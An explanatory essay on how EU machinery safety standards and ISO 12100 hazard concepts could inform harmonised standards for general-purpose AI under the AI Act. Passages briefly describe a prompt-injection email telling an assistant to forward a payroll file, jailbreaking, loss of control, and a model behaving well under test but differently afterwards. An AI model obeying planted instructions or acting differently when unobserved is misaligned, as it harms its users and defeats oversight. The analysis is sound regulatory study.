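# What Machinery Safety Standards Can Teach the Writers of European Standards for General-Purpose AI

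## How European law hands technical detail to standards bodies

Machinery safety standards are technical documents, written by private associations, on how to build a press, a saw or a robot arm so that it does not injure people nearby. European Union legislation states in broad terms how safe a product must be and leaves dimensions, test methods and design details to these standards. A manufacturer who follows the right standard does not have to argue each point with an inspector.

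In 2024 the EU extended this arrangement to artificial intelligence. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to AI inside products and to sensitive uses such as hiring. It also applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. European committees have written hundreds of safety standards for machines, but no legally recognised standards for general-purpose models. Whoever writes those could learn a good deal from the machinery standards, but could also copy the wrong things from them.

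### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical specifications into its directives. Every national government had to agree to every detail, so a directive on one type of product could take a decade, and by then the product had often changed. On 7 May 1985 ministers adopted a resolution on a "new approach", a term lawyers still use.

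Under the New Approach, legislators set only essential requirements, the broad safety duties that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. Standards bodies turn those duties into technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Manufacturers may meet the essential requirements without using one, but they must then prove that they have done so. If a product follows a harmonised standard, authorities must start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. This rule is called the presumption of conformity.

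Whoever chooses the measurements in a standard often also chooses how much safety the public gets. The idea was that politicians would decide the level of safety and leave only the measurements to engineers.

### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes laws. It starts work on a harmonised standard by sending the standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal order that names the legal requirements to cover. For most products the request goes to CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, or to CENELEC, its sister body for electrical equipment. Both are private non-profit associations in Brussels whose members are national standards organisations such as France's AFNOR. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, does similar work worldwide. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets CEN adopt an ISO text whole, which is how ISO 12100,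 the general standard on machinery risk, also became a European standard.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission, the committee's experts come from industry, society and academia and join through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors but do not draft the standards. The Commission checks each harmonised standard JTC 21 finishes against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the EU. A standard has no special legal effect without this publication, called citation.

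### One saw, from the drawing board to the CE mark

Suppose a small company wants to sell joinery workshops a circular saw bench, a steel table with a blade rising through a slot, where the worker feeds the wood by hand. In December 2026 the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, still governs the saw. The first version of the directive dates from 1989.

The designer begins with a risk assessment of how the saw could hurt someone, from installation through daily use to cleaning and repair. The blade can cut a hand or grip the wood and throw it back at the worker, and the noise, dust and wiring are also hazards. The designer then turns to the essential requirements in the directive's first annex. The manufacturer must prevent contact with moving parts where it could lead to accidents, and must fit guards or protective devices where a risk persists. The annex does not specify the guard's dimensions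 or how quickly the blade must stop.

Standards for woodworking saws specify technical details such as the position of the riving knife, a steel plate behind the blade that keeps the cut from closing, and how quickly the blade must stop after the worker switches it off, typically within ten seconds. They also set out how to check these details. The designer draws the saw to the standard's specifications, and the company builds and tests a prototype.

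The company then assembles a technical file with the drawings, the risk assessment, the test results and a list of the standards it applied, and it writes instructions for the user. Hand-fed saws are on the directive's list of especially dangerous machines, so the company may check the saw's conformity itself only if it followed cited standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national government has designated for the task. For machines not on the list, the manufacturer's own check is always enough.

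The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the saw. The mark is the manufacturer's own claim to have met the law, and no public authority grants it. Inspectors may later examine a saw, ask for the file and order the product off the market.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. In its note *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the new law as better suited to new technologies, with rules on software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI. The saw company's route to the CE mark stays much the same.

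### The two tracks of the AI Act

The AI Act has one track for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of such systems will have to meet essential requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness, among other things. The requirements apply from December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A machine builder would recognise most of this process, which has a product with a stated purpose, a set of requirements for it, a conformity assessment and a CE mark.

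The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however it is used. Article 53 sets duties for every provider. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep technical documentation and make it available to authorities and to companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

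The further duties in Article 55 apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the companies and people downstream. The market impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The 2024 version of the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities. These are roughly the models that people in the field call frontier models.

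The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The evaluation must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The evaluation duty has applied since August 2025, but no harmonised standard contains such protocols.

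Article 55 is much less detailed than the requirements for the saw. The Machinery Directive's annex runs to many pages, much of it about the machine itself, down to the lighting and the operator's seat. Article 55 lists four duties, all about what the provider must do. A committee drafting a standard for frontier models would therefore have to supply far more of the substance than the saw committee did.

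### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

In the meantime, providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the guide *Article 55*, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

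The Code carries less legal weight than a cited standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act dated 8 July 2026 and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in its recitals that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. For that reason, legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which they no longer thought necessary. Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it does not.

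Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to act on such a finding. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short.

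Formal steps still came quickly. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first requests for information to model providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in Europe. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

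The same newsletter covers an open letter from three civil-society groups, who object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check them. The CE mark on a saw is also a manufacturer's declaration, but an inspector with a stopwatch can test whether the blade stops within ten seconds.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The AI Act would originally have applied its high-risk requirements directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. The July amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, removed this direct application by moving machinery to a different section of the Act's first annex. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has AI standards of its own, manufacturers can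 use standards cited under the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call the result a two-year limbo and object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. EUROGIP instead reads the change as a reorganisation of the obligations, though it adds that much depends on what the Commission writes. The criticism of the delay is somewhat weaker because the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products start on the same day in 2028. The objection about standards is harder to dismiss, and it applies beyond machinery. If a robot maker builds in a general-purpose model, the model's provider still has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55.

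The Commission has not yet asked anyone to write a standard for those duties. Its request of May 2023, revised in June 2025, covers only high-risk systems. After missed deadlines, CEN and CENELEC published the first resulting standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists no request for general-purpose models, and there has been no public sign of one since.

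Article 40 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) obliges the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the duties on models. The words "as applicable" seem to leave room to wait, and the Commission chose to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that it wanted to test the Code of Practice first and base standards on that experience, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

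That date still looks realistic, perhaps a little hopeful. The high-risk request took almost three and a half years to produce one published standard, so at the same pace a request in early 2027 would yield a first standard for models in mid-2030. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules that would cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. It would repeal the present law on European standardisation, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), so a committee on general-purpose models may have to work under rules that have not yet been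 adopted.

The delay at least leaves time to study how machine builders have worked under this system since 1989, and to consider which of their lessons apply to a standard that nobody has written yet.

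## Hazard and harm: can a danger without a physical mechanism fit the definition?

A committee that drafts a safety standard for a machine starts by listing the machine's hazards. A designer can only remove or guard against a danger that somebody has identified, so any hazard the committee overlooks is usually missing from the finished standard. Machine builders take their definition of a hazard from ISO 12100. A committee for general-purpose AI would have to decide whether that definition covers dangers without a physical mechanism, such as a moving part or live wire.

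### Four definitions and a power press

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the current edition, defines four terms that build on one another. Harm is "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is a "circumstance in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard", and a hazardous event is an "event that can cause harm". Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

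A power press, for example, shapes sheet metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a die. The hazard is the ram closing on the die, which exists whenever the press runs, whether or not anyone is near. The hazardous situation begins when an operator reaches under the ram to place the next sheet. The hazardous event occurs if the ram then comes down unexpectedly, perhaps because the control system has a fault or somebody steps on the pedal, and the harm is a crushed hand.

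Distinguishing the hazard, the hazardous situation and the hazardous event is useful in practice. An automatic feeder removes the hazardous situation but leaves the ram as dangerous as before. A more reliable controller makes the hazardous event rarer but does not protect an operator whose hand is in the way when it happens.

Harm has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The 2010 edition leaves out damage to animals, property and the environment, so a press that ruins a load of steel has caused no harm, and neither has one that puts people out of work. The wording is also slightly ambiguous, because "physical" may apply only to "injury", in which case a mental illness counts as damage to health, or it may apply to "damage to health" as well. The Machinery Regulation avoids this problem by defining a hazard as a potential source of "injury or damage to health", without the word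 "physical".

ISO is now revising the standard. A third draft went out for a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a preview on an Italian safety site. The German standards body took comments until mid-September, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026). The drafters added passages on machine learning and cyber attacks but did not change the definition of harm.

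Anything that could injure somebody fits the definition of a hazard. An annex to the second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), sorts hazards into ten groups: mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, materials and substances, ergonomics, the surroundings in which the machine works, and combinations of these. Nearly every entry, though, is something a physicist or chemist could measure, such as a live part, a hot surface or dust. Viruses and bacteria appear under substances, with infection as a possible consequence. The clearest exception is "mental overload/underload", an ergonomic hazard that can lead to stress. The annex is not exhaustive, and designers must add any other hazards they find, but people tend to look for the kinds of thing already on the list.

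### Injury as a transfer of energy

The list fits a theory of accidents that American researchers worked out in the 1960s. The psychologist James Gibson argued in 1961 that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body. In falls, burns and electric shocks, energy reaches the body in a greater amount, or at a faster rate, than tissue can absorb. Gibson therefore proposed classifying accidents by the kind of energy involved rather than by place or activity, as statisticians had done.

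William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the US federal road-safety agency in 1966, developed this idea into a programme. He had trained in public health and applied its way of thinking about disease to injuries. Malaria has an agent, the parasite, and a carrier, the mosquito. In an injury the agent is energy, and the carrier may be a car or a press. Haddon also included injuries in which something interrupts the body's normal exchange of energy, as in drowning or freezing. The ISO annex has a matching entry, "lack of oxygen". By 1973 Haddon had listed ten strategies, from not building up the energy, through reducing it, holding it back and putting a barrier in its way, to emergency care and rehabilitation.

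This helped a great deal because earlier accident prevention had often concentrated on the careless worker, whereas a barrier protects careful and careless workers alike. The theory also gives designers a way to search for hazards. A press stores energy in its flywheel, raised ram, compressed air and electrical supply. An engineer who has traced each of these to the places where a person could come into contact with it has probably found most of the ways the press can injure someone.

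### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics who came to safety from software, set out the best-known alternative in 2004 and, at book length, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers, and the system is safe while they keep it within certain limits. An accident happens when their control is inadequate, even if no part has broken and the loss does not come from a release of energy.

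One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, and their sensors produced a brief signal like the one for touchdown. The software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines about forty metres above the surface. No component had broken. The engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, and the software did what its written requirements called for.

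Gravity did destroy the lander, as an energy theorist could point out, but the engineers already knew about gravity. They had overlooked a way the software could misjudge where the lander was. In Leveson's theory, every controller relies on an internal model of what it controls. Feedback has to keep that model accurate, and many accidents begin when it no longer matches the facts.

Leveson also defines a hazard differently, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A loss is anything the people concerned are unwilling to accept, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of secrets. For the press, the hazard under this definition is that the ram can move while a hand is under it. A designer can try to rule out that state altogether, but cannot remove the ISO hazard, the moving ram, because the press needs it to work.

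The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which Leveson divides into four kinds. A controller may fail to give a command needed for safety, give one that creates danger, give the right one at the wrong time, or stop a command too soon or continue it too long.

The drawback is that the analyst has no list of energies to start from. Someone must first decide which losses matter and then draw a diagram of who controls what. The diagram can extend up to company boards and ministries, and two competent teams may draw it differently.

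### A software fault and a stressful robot

Machinery standards cope rather well with control software, although it seems at first to strongly support Leveson's case. The Machinery Regulation requires that neither faults nor errors in the logic of a control system lead to hazardous situations. In ISO's scheme, the ram is still the source of harm, the operator is still the exposed person, and the software fault is one cause of the hazardous event, an unexpected stroke. The ISO draft treats attackers and learning systems in the same way. It lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the causes of machine malfunction, alongside power cuts and damaged floors. It also states that a cybersecurity breach "does not introduce new hazards" and should count as a possible trigger of hazardous events.

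This works for a press, because the ram is a hazard whether or not anyone hacks the machine. The scheme works less well for a company that supplies only the software. Suppose an engineer uses a general-purpose model to write the press's control program, and an error in the program lets the ram fall twice. The press maker can list the ram as a hazard and the error among the causes of a hazardous event. The model's provider has no such physical hazard to list, although it contributed to a hazardous event in a machine it has never seen. The same model may also have written code for ten thousand other machines.

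Psychological stress is a harder case, and machinery law itself covers it. The Machinery Directive already required makers to keep the operator's psychological stress to the minimum possible. The new regulation goes further. Its section on moving parts names the stress that interacting with a machine may cause when people and machines share a space. CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the standardisation request for machinery covers physical and psychological stress and cognitive workload, and that the European trade unions welcomed this.

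A worker might pack boxes all day next to a fast robot arm that has never touched anyone and whose sensors would stop it if it came close. If the worker still flinches at the arm, cannot predict where it will go next, and after some months sleeps badly and falls ill, then the source of harm is the way the robot moves, the exposed person is the worker, and the harm is damage to health. No distinct event triggers the harm, but ISO allows a hazardous event to extend over a long period. Noise that slowly destroys hearing works in much the same way.

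The definitions still cover this case, but Gibson's theory does not. The light and sound that reach the worker are harmless as energy and do damage only through how the worker interprets them. A colleague at the next bench may not mind the robot. A manufacturer can measure a machine's noise and print the figure in the manual, but no meter can measure how stressful a robot is. A chatbot that deepened a user's depression would also fit the definitions, and its maker would have the same trouble measuring the source of the harm.

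So the causal picture had begun to stretch before anyone tried to apply it to language models.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. The program had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked applicants down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers edited the program to ignore such terms, but they could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways.

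For a program that rates job applicants' CVs, the source of harm in ISO's terms would be the pattern the program has learned, the exposed person would be the applicant, and the triggering event would be a low score that leads to a rejection. The rejection falls outside ISO's definition of harm, because a lost job offer is neither an injury nor damage to health. The AI Act, however, protects the applicant because it covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore advised standard writers that product-safety standards could serve as a reference for AI but lacked a way to bring fundamental rights into risk assessment (*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*).

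If a committee added the denial of a fundamental right to its definition of harm, much of the scheme would work, but the hazardous event would be hard to define. Anyone can see a crushed hand, but discrimination often becomes visible only when somebody compares many applicants, because a single rejected applicant may have been the weaker candidate. The committee would therefore have to define the event for a group rather than for a single case, for example as a gap in selection rates between equally qualified men and women, and say how large a gap counts.

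### The systemic risks in the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the nearest thing that frontier models have to a hazard list. Companies that sign it must first list the risks that could be systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the broad types they choose from as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In every case they must then add four named risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how it might come about. ISO 12100 has a counterpart in its annex of tasks that bring people near a hazard, from loading a press to clearing a jam, but the Code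 leaves the number and detail of its scenarios to the company's judgement.

The table sets the four named risks into the machinery scheme.

| Risk | Potential source of harm | Exposed people | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | The toxic, infectious or radioactive agent, or further back the model's ability to help someone make it | Anyone the agent reaches | An attacker releases the agent |
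| Cyber offence | The model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software | Everyone who relies on the attacked system, such as a hospital's patients | Someone launches the attack |
| Harmful manipulation | The model's ability to persuade or deceive many people | The people it persuades, and those who live with their decisions | Often none that stands out among many conversations |
| Loss of control | The model, with whatever accounts and equipment it can operate | Potentially anyone | People try to correct or stop the model and fail |

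The death and disease caused by a biological weapon count as harm under even the narrowest reading of the ISO wording, and the virus belongs to a group on ISO's list. But the virus is not in the product. An attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and probably months of work to get from the model to the virus, and attackers are outside ISO's scheme anyway because the draft excludes illegal misuse. A committee could instead treat the model's ability to help the attacker as the hazard. That ability fits the definition because it is a potential source of harm, but microbiology textbooks fit for the same reason, so the definition gives a committee little help in deciding what to regulate.

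The AI Act deals with this by counting only risks that are specific to the most capable models. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to keep to that limit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties of this kind. The limit is sensible, but it makes a systemic risk different from a machine hazard. Unlike the danger of a press crushing someone's hand, which is the same whatever other presses can do, a model's systemic risk depends partly on what other models can do. A model that counts today could therefore stop counting as the frontier advances, even if its own abilities stay the same.

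Cyber offence fits the definition when it injures people, for example by stopping a hospital's ventilators, but not when criminals use the model to empty bank accounts. ISO's remark that a breach creates no new hazard doesn't help with the bank case, because it assumes that the breach affects a dangerous machine.

Harmful manipulation fits the definition worst of all. The Machinery Regulation defines an exposed person as someone wholly or partly inside a danger zone, which is a space in or around the machine. Suppose a model working for a client persuades a senior official to cancel an inspection programme. The official talked to the model but has suffered nothing, and may be pleased with the decision, while the people who suffer from it have never used the model. If the model manipulates an election instead, it is hard to say that any individual voter is harmed, although the country may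 be.

ISO's draft also uses the phrase "loss of control", to describe an operator who loses control of a hand-held or mobile machine. The hazard in that case is part of the machine, such as a saw blade, rather than the loss of control itself. A model has no such fixed hazard. Its hazard depends on what people have connected to it, which the provider may not know. A runaway model that can only write text to one user poses a very different hazard from one with a company's passwords and the authority to make payments.

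Leveson's model seems well suited to this case because it starts from control. But a controller relies on feedback, and engineers normally assume that the feedback may be noisy or late but is not designed to mislead them. If an AI model behaves well under test and differently afterwards, the feedback is unreliable in a way that depends on the system being controlled, whereas a press works the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

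### Risk to people and risk to an organisation's objectives

"Risk" has two meanings in standards, and in machinery it always means the risk that somebody comes to harm. The AI Act uses the word in the same sense, and the Code's drafters tied their list of systemic risks to that sense, although the Act does not define harm.

Management standards use the word "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the objectives of the organisation that applies the standard. Under this definition, an uncertain gain is also a risk. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for companies that want a system for managing their AI, belongs to this family.

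An employer who manages risk to objectives sees a biased hiring tool as a problem because it may bring a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. If the bias is hard to detect, the employer's risk is small, but the rejected applicant is harmed whether or not anyone finds out. The Joint Research Centre wrote in 2024 that existing international AI standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations. It said that this differed fundamentally from addressing risks to individuals, and that standards under the AI Act should address those risks instead.

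The Commission then acted on this distinction. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and refused to adopt it. It told the European Ombudsman, who was looking into complaints about how Europe makes its AI standards, that there were "foundational differences" between the two management systems in their understanding of risk and their overall objective. CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a European quality-management standard, which came out in October 2026.

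ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its objectives and decide how much weight to give the effects of its AI on others. One can object that the two meanings are still compatible, since the company may make other people's safety an objective and must assess how its AI affects individuals and society. The Joint Research Centre also thought some of the standard's clauses were good enough for new European standards to refer to. Leaving these choices to the company is reasonable in a voluntary standard for well-run firms, but much less so in a standard that gives a presumption of conformity with a law. The law exists partly to take that choice away, so the Commission seems to have been right.

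Anyone drafting a standard for frontier models will face the same temptation, and probably a stronger one, because much of what providers do about systemic risk consists of internal procedures, which are what management standards describe best.

### Widening "harm" or changing the causal picture

If the only problem is that "harm" means injury, a committee could easily fix it by keeping the machinery scheme and adding property, rights and institutions to the list of things that can be harmed. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises all writers of safety standards, is a good precedent because its definition of harm already includes damage to property and the environment. The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 leaves such damage out, but a note adds that the same process "can be equally effective" for it.

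European machinery law has once extended risk assessment beyond harm to people. Since a 2009 amendment, makers of pesticide sprayers have had to assess the risk that spray accidentally reaches the environment, and the new regulation on EUR-Lex requires them to follow the same steps they use to protect people. Little in the method had to change, because the sprayer has a tank and nozzles, the wind can carry the spray, and a stream takes the place of the exposed person.

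The sprayer was an easy case because only the victim was new. The path from source to victim was still physical, and the maker could shorten or block it. The hiring tool is somewhat similar because, once unequal treatment counts as harm, the provider can examine the source and measure the effect, even if that means measuring groups of people.

Widening the definition of harm would not make the risk from biological weapons any easier to place, because the difficulties come from the missing physical agent, the independent attacker and the comparison with other models. Nor would it help with most of the loss-of-control cases that worry people, since those end in deaths, which already count as harm. Manipulation needs changes to the definitions of both harm and hazard.

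Dangerous information can be compared to energy. It builds up in a model during training, it can escape, and it does damage when it reaches the wrong person. Several of Haddon's strategies also apply. A provider can leave certain material out of the training data, which corresponds to not building up the energy, or put a filter between the model and the user, which corresponds to a barrier. The analogy is useful but limited, because energy weakens as it spreads, while a set of instructions can be passed on a thousand times unchanged. A capable model can also work out a dangerous procedure from facts that are individually harmless, so there may be no stock of dangerous material for the provider to find and remove.

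Leveson's approach works better because it focuses on what the provider can do. The loss to avoid is deaths from an attack. The provider cannot prevent the attacker from releasing a virus, but it can influence the hazard, which is an earlier state in which a person who means to cause such deaths gets help from the model that would be hard to get elsewhere. The provider's control actions include granting access, blocking an answer, closing an account and publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

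The four kinds of unsafe action then correspond to specific failures by the provider. It may fail to block an answer that gives an attacker real help. It may block an answer that it should have allowed, such as a reply to a vaccine laboratory during an outbreak. It may close the account only after the attacker has the complete procedure. Or it may stop monitoring too soon, perhaps because a conversation has grown long or a large customer has negotiated an exemption. Publishing the weights stands out because the provider can then neither see what people do with the model nor withdraw it.

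Control analysis is a laborious basis for a standard, and it depends on the judgement of whoever draws the diagram. Committees like lists because a small firm can work through a list without hiring a specialist. A provider could also use control analysis to shift blame, by describing every accident as somebody else's failure of control. These are reasons for the committee to do the analysis once and put the results in the standard. Machinery committees already do this. A standard for one kind of machine lists the significant hazards that its experts have found, and the manufacturer must check whether its own product has others. An AI committee could still use ISO's vocabulary, and the separation of source, situation and event is worth keeping, as long as the source can be a state of the model and its safeguards as well as an object.

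For the high-risk systems that JTC 21 is working on, a wider definition of harm probably solves most of the problem. For frontier models, the description of how harm comes about matters more. For biological weapons, a committee could define the hazard as a person without specialist training being able to obtain, by any route of access that the provider offers, working help with a step that normally requires a specialist. Evaluators can test for this by trying to obtain such help and recording how often they succeed. A committee following machinery practice would be inclined to write only "biological weapons" in the hazard column, much as a press committee writes "crushing", but that entry would mean little because nobody can inspect a model for biological weapons.

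## Intended use: a machine has one, a general-purpose model does not

Listing a product's hazards requires some idea of what people will do with it. ISO 12100 therefore has the designer set the limits of the machine before identifying hazards: who will use it, for what, where and for how long. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot complete this step in the usual way, and most of the later steps in a machinery standard depend on it.

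### The limits of a machine

A band saw for wood and a band saw for meat can have much the same frame, motor and blade. But the wood saw stands in a dusty workshop, while the butcher's saw needs a thorough wash every day and its operator works with cold, greasy hands on a wet floor. The second draft of the revised standard (ISO, 2025) gives these two saws as an example of similar machines whose risks a designer must still assess separately.

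Use limits cover the machine's operating modes and the people around it. The designer considers whether operators will be professionals, apprentices or members of the public, and their strength, eyesight and dominant hand. The designer also considers others who may come near, such as operators of neighbouring machines, who know the dangers, and visiting children unaware of them. Space limits cover how far the parts move and how much room people need to operate and repair the machine. Time limits cover the life of the machine and its wearing parts, and the service intervals. The draft also mentions limits on any AI in the machine, such as the type of data used to train it.

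After fixing the limits, the designer can list the tasks people will perform and look for hazards in each. The limits also affect the estimate of risk, which takes into account how often and for how long people are near a hazard. A saw that runs for ten minutes a week in a garage presents a different risk from the same saw running all day in a factory.

The limits also affect which legal requirements apply. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a requirement binds the manufacturer only if the corresponding hazard exists when people use the machine as foreseen or in a foreseeable abnormal situation. The meat saw therefore has to meet hygiene rules for food machinery that don't apply to the wood saw.

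### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The current edition of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) defines intended use as using a machine "in accordance with the information for use provided in the instructions". Because the manufacturer writes the instructions, this definition on its own would let a manufacturer escape responsibility for almost any accident by forbidding in the manual whatever led to it.

The standard closes this gap by also making the designer consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use "in a way not intended by the designer" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The 2025 draft's examples include reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of attention, taking the easiest way through a task, and pressure to keep the machine running. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.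 KAN, a German body that looks after occupational safety in standardisation, considers it important in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* that standards cover such misuse as well as intended use.

"Misuse" in this sense includes deliberate acts but does not imply bad intentions. A worker who tapes down the switch on a guard usually does so because the guard slows the work or gets in the way of a task. Under the draft, designers are to consider such incentives when they estimate the risk. Often the best solution is to design a guard that nobody has a reason to defeat.

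The 2025 draft excludes illegal misuse from the assessment, as well as misuse that is not readily predictable. Even an entirely predictable act is therefore left out if it breaks the law. The maker of a chainsaw has to consider the user who climbs a ladder with it, but not the user who attacks a neighbour with it.

### Attackers enter machinery safety

This boundary became harder to defend once machines had network connections. The ISO/TR 22100 series of technical reports explains how ISO 12100 relates to neighbouring subjects such as ergonomics and machine learning, and its fourth part (ISO, 2018) covers cybersecurity. It states that intentional abuse lies outside ISO 12100 but that it is reasonable for manufacturers to consider it anyway. An intruder could raise a machine's speed or force to a dangerous level, erase its error messages or, in a food plant, lower the temperature below the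 point that kills germs. The report does not cover physical tampering to defeat safeguards, and its advice on cybersecurity is only guidance.

The Machinery Regulation turns part of this guidance into law. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must record any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Legislators have thus extended foreseeability from mistakes to attacks. ISO is moving the same way, somewhat awkwardly, with a 2025 draft that still excludes illegal misuse but adds in the next sentence that designers must consider cyber threats that could affect safety. According to Certifico, the third draft also lists a draft European standard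 on protection against corruption, prEN 50742.

These rules concern an outsider who interferes with a machine so that it endangers the people near it. Some attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, look much the same. Suppose a company gives an assistant built on a general-purpose model access to its email, and an outsider sends a message with hidden instructions to forward the payroll file. If the assistant controlled a machine and the hidden instructions told it to override a speed limit, the regulation's wording would cover the attack.

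Jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into giving an answer that its provider trained it to refuse, is a looser match. The user defeats a safeguard, as the worker with the tape does, but the worker wants to finish a job and mostly risks their own hands, whereas the jailbreaker may want the harm that the safeguard should prevent. Making the safeguard less of a nuisance would not stop such a user.

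Machinery practice has no counterpart for a criminal who misuses a model without tricking it. Someone planning to break into a company's network may ask a model to look for flaws in a program, in the same words as a tester the company has hired. The model then helps the criminal by doing what its provider designed it to do.

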